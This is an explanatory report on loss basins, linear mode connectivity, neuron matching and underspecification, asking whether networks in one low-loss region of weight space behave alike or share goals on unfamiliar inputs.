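# Loss basins in weight space and what they reveal about a neural network's behavior and goals

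## What is a loss basin, and what does the straight-line test measure?

A loss basin is a region of low error in the space of all the weights a neural network could have. To test whether two trained networks share a basin, researchers usually blend their weights in varying proportions and check whether every blend still does well on some set of examples. The test needs no further training and is now a common way to check whether two training runs reached "the same" solution. For AI safety, the interesting question is whether networks in the same basin also act alike on unfamiliar inputs or pursue the same goals.

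A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in a large formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and large language models have many billions. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over a set of examples. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and moves all the weights slightly that way. Each step normally uses only a small random batch of examples, so two runs that start from the same weights end up with different weights if the batches come in a different order.

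If a network had only two weights, we could draw its loss as a map, where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. Weight space extends this map to one dimension per weight, and each point in it is one complete setting of the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives the usual picture of training as a ball rolling downhill on this landscape. If the landscape is convex, like a bowl, the ball rolls to the bottom wherever it is dropped. Useful networks have nonconvex landscapes, which are more like scattered craters, and the ball may come to rest in any crater.

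The crater picture is helpful, but it comes from two-dimensional slices of a space with millions of dimensions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) calls it incomplete because points that look isolated in a slice may be connected by a low-loss path that leaves the slice.

### Measuring a barrier

Call the weights of the two trained networks θ₀ and θ₁. For any number a between 0 and 1, the interpolated network has the weights

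θₐ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁.

If some weight is 2.0 in one network and 4.0 in the other, it is 2.5 in the blend at a = 0.25, and the same rule applies to every other weight. The blend is a working network that nobody trained, and one can measure its loss L like any other's. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

B = max over a of [L(θₐ) − (1 − a)L(θ₀) − aL(θ₁)].

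Suppose the loss is 0.10 at one end of the line, 0.20 at the other, and 0.45 at the midpoint. The weighted average at the midpoint is 0.15, so the excess there is 0.30. If no other point on the line has a larger excess, the barrier is 0.30. The barrier cannot be negative, because the excess is zero at each end. Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero on a stated dataset ("mode" is an older word for a trained, low-loss solution).

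*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) use this formula. Other papers subtract the plain average of the two end losses at every point. The two methods agree when the end losses are equal, but otherwise the plain average can give a positive barrier where there is no bump. If the loss climbs evenly from 0.10 to 0.20 along the line, the highest loss is 0.20 and the plain average is 0.15, so the barrier is 0.05, while the weighted formula gives zero. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain average but restricts the definition to networks with roughly equal losses, which keeps the discrepancy small.

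A single maximum also doesn't show how performance varies along the path. Kiss and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of wide image classifiers, after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's. Accuracy a tenth of the way along the line was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer end, then dropped toward the middle.

### Straight paths, curved paths and convex regions

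Two independently trained networks usually fail the straight-line test badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained a standard image classifier twice on a dataset with ten classes of image. Halfway along the line between the two resulting networks, test error reached 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Yet they could connect the same kind of pair by a path with a single bend, along which the loss hardly changed. They found where to put the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and adjusting the bend to lower the loss there. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same result by another method. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two trained ones, then moved each intermediate network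 at right angles to the chain to reduce its loss, until the loss was low along the whole chain.

A curved path is found by searching, and its bend alone has as many adjustable numbers as the network has weights. The search has many solutions. When Garipov and colleagues ran it twice between the same two networks, which were 50 units apart, the resulting bends were 29.6 units apart. A straight line has nothing to adjust, so it is a much harder test. It is also more informative, because if nearly every pair of good networks has some low-loss curved path, we learn little about a particular pair from finding one.

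This evidence helps explain why the field moved to straight lines. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter reported the first low-loss straight path between separately trained networks. Their networks were small, started from the same weights, and trained on separate portions of a set of handwritten digits. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues named this property in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) and found it in much larger image classifiers. They used fork experiments, in which two copies of a partly trained network finish training with different randomness. They expected curved paths to join all the networks they examined, so only a straight path could distinguish one pair from another. Work on curved paths has continued, and in 2026 Yao and colleagues found them between independently trained image generators and between models that match pictures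 to captions.

Papers don't all use the word "basin" in the same way. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) counts two solutions as being in the same basin when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier but a flat curved path connects them. This report defines a basin as a region of low loss whose networks are linearly mode connected, so those two solutions are in different basins.

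Having a low straight line between every pair of networks is a weaker condition than having all of them in one low convex region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so if three networks share a low convex region, they can be averaged in any proportions and the loss will stay low. Low barriers between each pair don't guarantee this. For example, three networks could sit at the corners of a triangle with a loss of 0.10 at every corner and everywhere along the edges, but with a hill in the middle that rises to 0.60. All three barriers are zero, yet the equal average of the three networks is a bad network. A line from one corner to the middle of the opposite edge would cross the hill, but the pairwise test doesn't include that line because it only covers lines between two trained networks.

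Juneja and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of basin. For any number of networks in it, the loss of every weighted average of the networks stays within a small tolerance ε of the same weighted average of their losses. They note that pairwise connection is necessary but not sufficient for this. Their plots of planes through three language classifiers show raised loss in the middle of the triangle the classifiers form, even for some trios with fairly low loss along the edges.

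Two networks can each have a low-loss straight path to a third without having one to each other. Sharma and colleagues trained networks A, B and C independently, reordered the hidden units of A and B to match C's, then measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier shrank as they made the networks wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched A to B directly. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) proposes a geometry that allows for this, a star-shaped set whose center has a low-loss straight path to every member, though the members may lack such paths to each other.

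Yunis found stronger evidence for convex regions by forking many copies from a single partly trained network and sampling random weighted averages of the finished copies. When the fork came late enough, the averages almost always had lower training loss than the nearest finished copy. The copies also spread out in as many directions as their number allowed, so the region was not a thin sliver. This evidence covers only sampled points in the region, and only networks that share their early training.

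### What the result depends on

Whether two networks count as linearly connected depends on at least the dataset, the measure of error, the threshold and the way the weights are written down.

The result of the test can depend on which images are used, even when they come from the same source. Frankle and colleagues measured barriers on both training and test images. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, forked copies met their standard on the test images if the fork came about 16% of the way through training. On the training images, no fork they tried was late enough. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) show a more extreme case in a single network. Using 1,000 images, they constructed directions in weight space along which the network's outputs on those images stayed almost constant over some distance. Along the same directions, its outputs on held-out images began to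 change immediately.

The size of a barrier also depends on whether it is measured in loss or error. Classification error depends only on whether the network's top answer is right, while the usual cross-entropy loss also depends on how confident the network is. If the network's probability for the correct label falls from 0.99 to 0.60 along the line, the loss on that example rises from 0.01 to 0.51 and the error stays the same. Frankle and colleagues used error, and Juneja and colleagues used loss, so "barrier" refers to different quantities in the two papers.

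The threshold for counting a rise in error as a barrier is partly a matter of convention. Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced points on each line and counted a barrier only if error rose by at least two percentage points. Sharma and colleagues describe a threshold set at the expected noise in the measurement. A pair of networks near the boundary could pass under one threshold and fail under the other.

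The dependence on coordinates is the least obvious of these and probably the most important for interpretation. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and then w₂, and should return the input unchanged. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both do this for every input. Their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies the input by about 3. For an input of 1, the squared error there is about 4.1, so the barrier is about 4.1 between two networks that compute the same function. Yet a curved path along which the product of the weights stays at 1 joins them at zero loss. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*. For a broad class of networks, rescaling two adjacent layers in this way yields pairs of zero-loss solutions with an arbitrarily high barrier between them, even though a zero-loss curve connects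 them. Permutation symmetry, which means that reordering hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged, has a similar effect. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes such symmetries as a major practical obstacle to the straight-line test.

### Weights, function, behavior and goal

In everyday use, "the same model" can mean the same weights or the same function, and the toy network shows the difference. Its weights are a point in weight space. Its function is the map from every possible input to the network's output. The weights determine the function, but many different settings of the weights can produce the same one.

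Behavior is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, such as the test set or a set of off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. The network's function determines its behavior on any such set. However, observing the network on finitely many inputs is not enough to determine the function, because two networks can agree on every test example and differ on other inputs.

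For alignment purposes, a goal is an outcome that a system pursues across varied situations, and observers have to infer it from the system's behavior in them. Suppose a warehouse robot trains only in buildings where the charging station stands beside a red door. Heading for the charger and heading for the door look the same there, so observers need a building where the two are far apart to tell which the robot is doing. Even then, one test would be weak evidence of a goal, because the robot would have to pursue the same outcome across many different layouts.

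The barrier depends on both the networks' weights, which determine the line between them, and their behavior, because the loss along that line is measured on actual examples. But the loss, as Lanzillotta and Hofmann put it, compresses all of a network's outputs into one number. Suppose a dataset has two examples. One network has a loss of 0.1 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and the other network has the reverse. Both average 0.3, and the average could stay at 0.3 all along the line between them, with one answer getting steadily worse while the other gets better. The barrier would then be zero even though the two networks do badly on different examples.

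This freedom shrinks as networks fit the data better. With squared error, a loss of exactly zero leaves only one possible output for each example, so all networks along a zero-loss line give the same outputs on that dataset. Their outputs on other inputs can still differ. Networks also rarely reach zero loss on real test sets. Draxler and colleagues joined image classifiers by curved low-loss paths, and any two of the deeper networks shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images.

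A barrier is defined by average loss on one dataset, along one path through weight space. It is an empirical question whether two networks with a low barrier between them also tend to compute similar functions, behave similarly on unfamiliar inputs or have similar goals, and the answer may well differ for each of the three.

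## How can two networks that compute the same thing lie in different basins?

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its output. Rescaling the weights can also leave the function unchanged, as in the toy network whose weights could be 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Reordering matters more in practice because the order of the units is set by chance in every training run from a random start.

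### Reordering hidden units

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Each unit in the next layer multiplies that output by another weight and adds it to the weighted outputs of the other hidden units. Suppose we swap the third and seventh units of a layer by exchanging their incoming weights, their biases and their outgoing weights. Every unit in the next layer now adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the network's output doesn't change for any input.

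Suppose a layer computes h = σ(Wx + b) and the next layer receives Vh. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P replaces W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the layer's output becomes Ph, and the next layer receives VPᵀPh, which equals Vh.

The n units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, so ten units give 3,628,800 copies of the same function, provided no two units are identical. The counts for separate layers multiply. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of copies at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a small network with three layers of 512 units, and at about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The paper's upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸².

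The smallest useful example has two hidden units. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the network be

f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x).

With weights (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network computes |x|. The reordered copy (−1, 1) also computes |x|. A fraction a of the way from the first to the second, the weights are (1 − 2a, 2a − 1) and the output is |1 − 2a||x|. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, the squared error on each is

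(1 − |1 − 2a|)².

This is 0 at both ends, 0.25 a quarter of the way along, and 1 in the middle, where both weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. The barrier between the two networks is therefore 1, even though they give the same output on every input.

Here every path between the two networks, even a curved one, crosses a barrier, because w₁ has to pass through zero. When it does, the one remaining unit can handle only positive inputs or only negative ones, so the average squared error is at least 0.5. Adding a third unit with weight 0 makes a path with zero error possible. The third unit takes over the positive inputs from the first, the first takes over the negative inputs from the second, and the second takes over the positive inputs from the third. The straight line between (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) still has a barrier of 1. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved more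 generally in 2021 that, for networks with no spare units, adding one unit per layer is enough to connect all the reordered copies.

Rescaling also works on a single relu unit, provided its bias is scaled along with its incoming weights. Zhao and colleagues showed that the barrier created by rescaling can stay arbitrarily high even after the best possible reordering of the last hidden layer. But their constructions need very large weights, and they also proved that limiting the size of the weights limits the barrier for rescaled copies of a given solution. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, argue that gradient descent tends to balance the sizes of weights in neighboring layers, which favors some rescalings over others. It has no such preference among orderings, because if we reorder the starting weights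 and train on the same batches, we get the reordered version of the same final network.

### Fifty networks with nearly the same answers

Real training runs never give exact copies like these, but they can give networks that behave almost alike yet fail the straight-line test by a wide margin. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on a number theory problem, classifying elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). Each network's input was 128 numbers derived from the curve. The networks had the same design, with about 500,000 weights each, but different random seeds.

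All of them were about 99% accurate. Konda tested all 1,225 pairs at 21 points along the line between each pair, without any reordering or rescaling, and defined the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy on the line. This definition uses accuracy instead of loss and includes the networks' own 1% of errors, but that hardly matters for barriers this large. They ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. Since the two classes are nearly equal in size, guessing would give a barrier of about 0.5. At the worst point of the worst line, the blended network was right only 11% of the time, so it mostly gave the opposite of the correct answer.

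On the test curves, though, the two networks in a pair gave the same answer 99.2% of the time on average, and every pair agreed more than 98.8% of the time. High agreement is partly a result of high accuracy, because any two networks that are each 99% accurate on a yes-or-no question must agree on at least 98% of cases. The errors are more informative. The average network was wrong on about 0.9% of curves, so two networks with no errors in common would disagree on about 1.8%. The pairs disagreed on 0.8%, which means that the two networks shared roughly half of their mistakes. If the errors were independent, they would share about one in a hundred. Some of the overlap presumably comes from curves that are hard for any method to classify from 128 numbers.

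In all 50 networks, the first layer also gave more attention to inputs at prime-numbered positions than to the others, which makes sense because the values at prime positions determine the rest. The disagreements between networks showed no sign of separate clusters and looked like small independent deviations from one shared solution. Konda concludes that the networks effectively compute the same function. In the stricter sense of "function" used here they don't, since a typical pair gives different answers on about 100 of the roughly 12,500 test curves. The agreement also covers only curves from the same database as the training data, and about 60% of the test curves had exactly the same input numbers as a training curve. The networks therefore seem to behave very similarly on familiar inputs, probably by similar methods.

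So a large barrier without neuron matching can't show that two networks compute different functions. The |x| example proves this, and the elliptic-curve networks suggest that such barriers are common between networks that compute the same function. Konda plausibly attributes the barriers to symmetries, but the experiment didn't test whether matching would remove them.

### Can matching put independent runs in one basin?

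If independent runs are separated mainly by the order of their neurons, undoing the reordering should remove the barrier between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions that gradient descent finds can be reordered so that there is no barrier between any two of them. They called the conjecture bold, and their evidence was indirect. They proved a version for networks with one wide hidden layer, but only at random initialization, before training. They also trained more than 3,000 networks and found that barriers between independent runs looked much like barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network.

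Ainsworth and colleagues pointed out a gap in the second argument. The same pattern would appear if every pair of solutions had a barrier between them, whether or not they were reorderings of each other. To support the conjecture, one has to find the right reordering and show that the barrier goes away. The number of orders rules out trying them all, so they proposed three methods of neuron matching:

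- Activation matching runs both networks on the same training examples and records how strongly each unit responds. It then pairs the units in each layer so that the total squared difference between their responses is as small as possible. Fast exact algorithms exist for this pairing problem.
- Weight matching uses no data and looks for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. This is harder, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next. With more than one hidden layer the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The method therefore finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. The result may not be the best overall.
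- The third method starts from weight matching and adjusts the order by training, with the aim of lowering the loss at the midpoint of the line. It gave the lowest barriers and took by far the most computation.

Weight matching took 3 seconds for the small three-layer network and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, weight matching gave the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets, which are much deeper. This result used versions of ResNet-20 up to 32 times the usual width. For ordinary ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%.

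This is good evidence that neuron order accounts for much of the barrier between independent runs, but width complicates the interpretation. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without matching them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, the averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. Weight matching didn't help. The gap with matching was 5.1 points, and the difference between the two gaps was within the noise. The loss barrier was also small, but only after the researchers multiplied the averaged network's outputs by a constant to correct its confidence, which doesn't change its top answer.

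Ito and colleagues explain this layer by layer. In wide enough networks, the two sets of units barely interfere with each other when averaged. Each layer of the blend produces approximately the sum of what the two original networks produce there, halved for every layer passed. The blend's final answer is then close to the one we would get by averaging the two networks' outputs. But averaging the outputs of two good classifiers usually works well even if they make different mistakes. So a low barrier at extreme width may only mean that there is room for two different solutions side by side, which makes it weaker evidence that the two runs found the same one.

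### One reordering per pair, or one for all?

The conjecture is also easy to confuse with a weaker claim. Sharma and colleagues separate the two:

- Weak connectivity: for every pair of networks, some reordering of one removes the barrier to the other. The reordering may be different for each pair.
- Strong connectivity: each network has a single reordering, chosen once, and after everyone has been reordered there is no barrier between any two.

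Suppose there are three networks, A, B and C. Under the weak claim, we might have to order B's neurons one way to connect it to A and another way to connect it to C. Under the strong claim, one order works for both. Only the strong claim implies that all the networks lie in one basin after reordering.

Sharma and colleagues say that earlier experiments, including those in *Git Re-Basin*, support only the weak claim. In their own test, they matched two networks to a third and found that the remaining barrier shrank as the networks got wider. This result gives the strong claim some support but doesn't establish it.

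They have better evidence for an intermediate claim, that one reordering of units works for two whole training runs. They trained two image classifiers from different starting points, found a reordering from the final weights, and applied it to the saved copies from earlier in training. The reordering lowered the error barrier between the finished networks from around 70 percentage points to between 3 and 8, and the barrier was also in that range at every earlier stage of training. The same reordering also connected new copies forked from the two runs, as long as the fork came late enough for copies of the same run to share a basin. So the correspondence between units holds throughout the runs and across the basins they end in, not just between the two final networks.

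### What a failed match means

Neuron matching often leaves a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues report that matching failed for networks of ordinary width, networks early in training, and some simple digit classifiers trained with an unsuitable learning rate. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained after matching ResNet-20 networks at the usual width and at twice that width.

Some failures come from normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Batch normalization uses averages collected during training, which no longer fit once the weights are blended and have to be recomputed. Group normalization assigns units to groups by their position in the layer, so reordering the units arbitrarily changes the function. Layer normalization treats all the units in a layer alike and caused no trouble. The architecture also matters. ConvNeXt, a newer image classifier,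 has surprisingly few permutation symmetries to exploit.

In other cases a good reordering exists but the search misses it. Sharma and colleagues showed this by taking the reordering found at the end of training and applying it to earlier saved copies of the networks. It worked on nearly all of them, but weight matching applied to those same copies found nothing useful before about the 80th pass through the data. The search also fell short after they removed most of the weights from two trained networks. Matching the pruned networks directly left a higher barrier than reusing the reordering found for the full ones. Weight matching seems to rely on large weights, which take time to develop.

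Transformers have further symmetries that reordering doesn't cover. For example, one can rotate the shared channel that carries information between layers and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small language models of the GPT-2 type and found a loss barrier of 4.35 between them. The best reordering they found lowered it to 1.58. Allowing rotations as well, and tuning them to lower the loss on the line, reduced it to 0.41. For small image transformers, the same procedure removed the barrier completely. When they calculated the rotation from the weights alone, without tuning, the language-model barrier was still 1.57, and most of that was due to a slightly wrong rotation.

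Even a perfect search over all reorderings would not always find one that removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two tiny networks that classify points in a square according to whether they lie in the upper left quarter. One checks the vertical position in its first layer and the horizontal position in its second, and the other checks them in the opposite order. Working through the formulas shows that both networks give exactly the same output everywhere in the square, yet none of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier. Halfway between the two networks' weights, the first layer either ignores the input or depends only on the difference between the two coordinates, so the later layers don't receive enough information to determine which quarter a point is in.

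These networks are handmade, so they don't refute a conjecture about what gradient descent finds. Ainsworth and colleagues think that conjecture is practically impossible to refute for realistic networks, because a failed search can't rule out that a good reordering exists. For any particular pair, a successful match proves that a low-loss line exists, but a failed match might be due to a poor search, a missing symmetry or a real difference between the networks. Some barriers that remain after matching do go with different generalization, but only tests of the networks' behavior can establish that.

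## How differently can networks in one basin behave?

Networks in the same basin can give opposite answers to the same input. The straight-line test measures only average loss on a chosen dataset, so networks that pass it can make different mistakes on that dataset and can behave in any way on inputs outside it. Trained networks in one basin do seem to differ somewhat in practice, though they usually behave more alike than networks from different basins.

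### Opposite answers and no barrier

Consider again the warehouse robot that trains only in buildings where the charging station stands beside a red door. Let x₁ be the position of the station and x₂ the position of the door, with positive numbers to the robot's right and negative numbers to its left. The robot steers by the output of a very small model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and the correct output is x₁, the position of the station. In every training example x₁ = x₂.

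The weights (1, 0) make the robot head for the station, and the weights (0, 1) make it head for the door. The weights a fraction a of the way from the first to the second are (1 − a, a). If the station and the door are both at position x, the output is (1 − a)x + ax = x, so the loss is zero everywhere on the line and there is no barrier. If the station is instead one step to the right and the door one step to the left, the input is (1, −1). The first network then outputs +1, the second outputs −1, and the network halfway between them outputs 0, so its robot stays still.

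Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss, so the basin also contains (100, −99), which outputs 199 on the input (1, −1). There is therefore no limit to how much the outputs of two networks in this basin can differ on an input that training left out.

Adding the missing input to the dataset doesn't create a barrier. The correct output for (1, −1) is 1, and the blend's output is 1 − 2a, so its squared error is 4a², which rises from 0 at one end of the line to 4 at the other. The weighted average of the errors at the two ends is 4a, which is at least as large as 4a² everywhere on the line. The barrier is therefore still zero, even though the second network's loss of 4 shows that something is wrong with it.

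The general reason is Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Squared error is convex in a network's outputs, and cross-entropy is convex in the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the outputs change linearly along the path, so that for every input x

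f(x; θₐ) = (1 − a)f(x; θ₀) + a f(x; θ₁).

Then for each example, the loss of the blend is at most the weighted average of the two networks' losses. Averaging over all the examples gives

L(θₐ) ≤ (1 − a)L(θ₀) + aL(θ₁),

so the barrier is zero on every dataset, however different the two functions are.

A network's outputs usually don't change linearly with its weights. They do between two networks that differ only in their final layer, because that layer adds up weighted signals from the layers before it. One network's final layer could rely on the shapes in an image and the other's on the textures, and no loss barrier could separate them. In the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues studied, averaging two networks' weights also gave roughly the average of their outputs. In such cases, a zero barrier is no evidence that the networks behave alike. By the same argument, when the loss is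 convex, a positive barrier shows that blending the two networks' weights does something other than mix their outputs, but it doesn't measure how much the networks differ.

### Many predictors that fit the same data

The two-feature model is a small example of a common problem called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

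Underspecification differs from cases where the training data are misleading. For example, one classifier for skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If the ink reflects information that isn't in the rest of the image, the most accurate predictor on that data has to use it, and every well-trained copy will have the same flaw. With underspecification, a predictor without the flaw would fit the data just as well, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which predictor training produces. Copies trained identically except for the seed can then behave differently in use.

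One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples uses real data and a model simple enough for Jensen's inequality to apply. They predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from their genes, using a large British health database. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor needs only one variant from each such group, and it makes little difference which. They built 1,000 predictors that used different representatives of these groups. All of them did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and a predictor's rank on British participants correlated only weakly with its rank on non-British participants (the rank correlation was 0.135).

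These predictors are linear and scored by squared error. So if we write each one as a list of weights on all the variants, with zeros for those it leaves out, the line between any two has no barrier on either group of people. The 1,000 predictors therefore lie in one basin, but they differ greatly in how well they carry over to a new population.

Another of their examples shows how the answer can depend on the coordinates. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days and β = 0.15 per day with D = 20 days both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But by the standard formula, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30%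 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues plot two fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

If we describe recovery by its daily rate, 1/D, the midpoint between the two settings has β = 0.225 and a recovery rate of 0.125. The epidemic still grows at 0.1 per day there, so there is no barrier. If we describe recovery by its duration, D, the midpoint has D = 12.5 and the epidemic grows at 0.145 per day, which fits the data badly and so creates a barrier. The two settings therefore share a basin only when we use the recovery rate, although their forecasts disagree by the same amount in both cases.

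D'Amour and colleagues also studied large neural networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies' accuracy hardly varied (75.9%, plus or minus 0.11 points). In each area they studied, including medical imaging and language processing, choices like the seed affected performance on specially designed test inputs but made no difference to ordinary test accuracy. They did not measure the loss barriers between networks, which are usually large when the networks are trained from different random starts. Their results for deep networks therefore show that good test performance does not determine important behavior, but they do not show how much that behavior varies within a single basin.

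### Low loss with falling accuracy

Classification error, the share of wrong answers, isn't a convex function of the outputs, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it. The error can rise along a line even when the loss falls.

Suppose two networks sort images into two classes, and each is wrong on a different tenth of the images. When a network is right, it scores the correct class 2 points above the other class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.13. When it is wrong, it scores the correct class 10 points below the other, which gives a loss of 10. Each network's average loss is about 1.11. If the blend halfway between them averages their scores, it scores the correct class 4 points below the other on every image that either network gets wrong. The blend is wrong on 20% of images, twice as many as either network, but it is less confident in its mistakes, so its average loss is lower,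 at 0.91.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found a mismatch between loss and accuracy in trained networks. They started two copies of a network from the same weights and trained each on a different half of CIFAR-10. For simple networks with three hidden layers, there was no barrier in test loss between the two copies, yet blends of their weights were on average about 16 percentage points less accurate than the two trained networks. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which had raised the test loss of both networks. Blending partly reversed that rise without improving accuracy.

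They also trained networks of this kind from different starting weights. On the training images, there was a clear barrier between the networks, and accuracy fell by about 80% along the line connecting them. On the test images, the loss only flattened out along the same line. Someone who looked at test loss alone might have concluded that the two networks shared a basin.

A third experiment used satellite photographs taken in different bands of light, with each network trained on a single band. The barriers were very small, but the blends' precision was up to 15% lower, and it fell most when the two bands were far apart in frequency.

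In all three experiments, the two trained networks perform well, but the blends between them are less accurate. The blends are also in the low-loss region, so low loss along a line doesn't guarantee that the answers stay equally good along it. Measuring error as well as loss, on both training and test data, would catch these particular cases.

### Inputs too rare to affect the average

No choice of error measure helps with inputs that hardly ever occur. Suppose two networks give the same outputs on all but a fraction p of inputs, and the loss on a single example is always between 0 and M. Then

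|L(θ₀) − L(θ₁)| ≤ pM,

because the ordinary inputs contribute nothing to the difference and each rare input contributes at most M. The same reasoning limits the barrier. If all the blends also give those shared outputs on ordinary inputs, any excess loss has to come from the rare ones, so the barrier is at most pM as well. (Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so M then depends on how confident the networks can be in a wrong answer.)

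For classification error M is 1. If the two networks differ on one input in a million, their error rates differ by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A random test sample of 10,000 inputs will probably not contain even one input on which they differ. The chance that it does is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about three million test inputs. Yet a system that handles 100 million inputs a day would meet about 100 of these rare ones every day.

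In practice, tests for barriers are much coarser than this. Under the two-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues, a pair of networks would still pass if their blends gave wrong answers on nearly 2% of the inputs that the original networks get right.

We can easily construct two networks that share a basin and differ only on rare inputs. We add one ReLU unit to a network and choose its incoming weights and bias so that it outputs zero on every ordinary input and a positive number on the rare ones. We then make two copies, setting the unit's outgoing weight to 0 in one and 5 in the other. Every blend of the two has an outgoing weight between 0 and 5, which affects the output only on rare inputs, so the loss on ordinary data is exactly constant along the line between them. On the rare inputs, we can make the two copies' outputs differ as much as we like by replacing the 5 with a larger weight,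 such as 500.

Trained networks contain units somewhat like this one. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that wider image classifiers develop channels (groups of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image) that are active on very few images. The weights leading into such a channel can change a good deal without affecting the network's outputs on the other images. Small networks had less room for such changes. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann halved the width of one digit classifier, the channels in its last convolutional layer no longer left any.

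This argument shows that a low barrier between two networks can't rule out differences on rare inputs. Networks that differ only on rare inputs don't always share a basin, because reordering the hidden units can put a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. The argument doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces networks that share a basin but differ on rare inputs. But the possibility matters because many of the situations most important for safety are rare in test data.

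### How much variety does one basin contain in practice?

Most research on this question comes from work on ensembles. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, not their weights, and it does better than its members only if they make different mistakes. If all the networks in a basin behaved alike, an ensemble of them would do no better than a single network.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared independently trained networks with networks sampled from around a single training run. Their sampling methods included stepping away from the finished weights in random directions and drawing each weight from a bell curve with the same mean and spread that the weight had late in training. They trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the networks' predictions differed, including on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

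The Jensen–Shannon divergence between networks is zero if they all assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. On the house numbers, it was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks saved at different points in one run, and 0.155 for steps in random directions. For networks sampled from bell curves, it was 0.087 when the weights varied together as they had in training and 0.034 when each weight varied separately. The networks sampled from around one run therefore differed from each other 9% to 40% as much as independent runs did.

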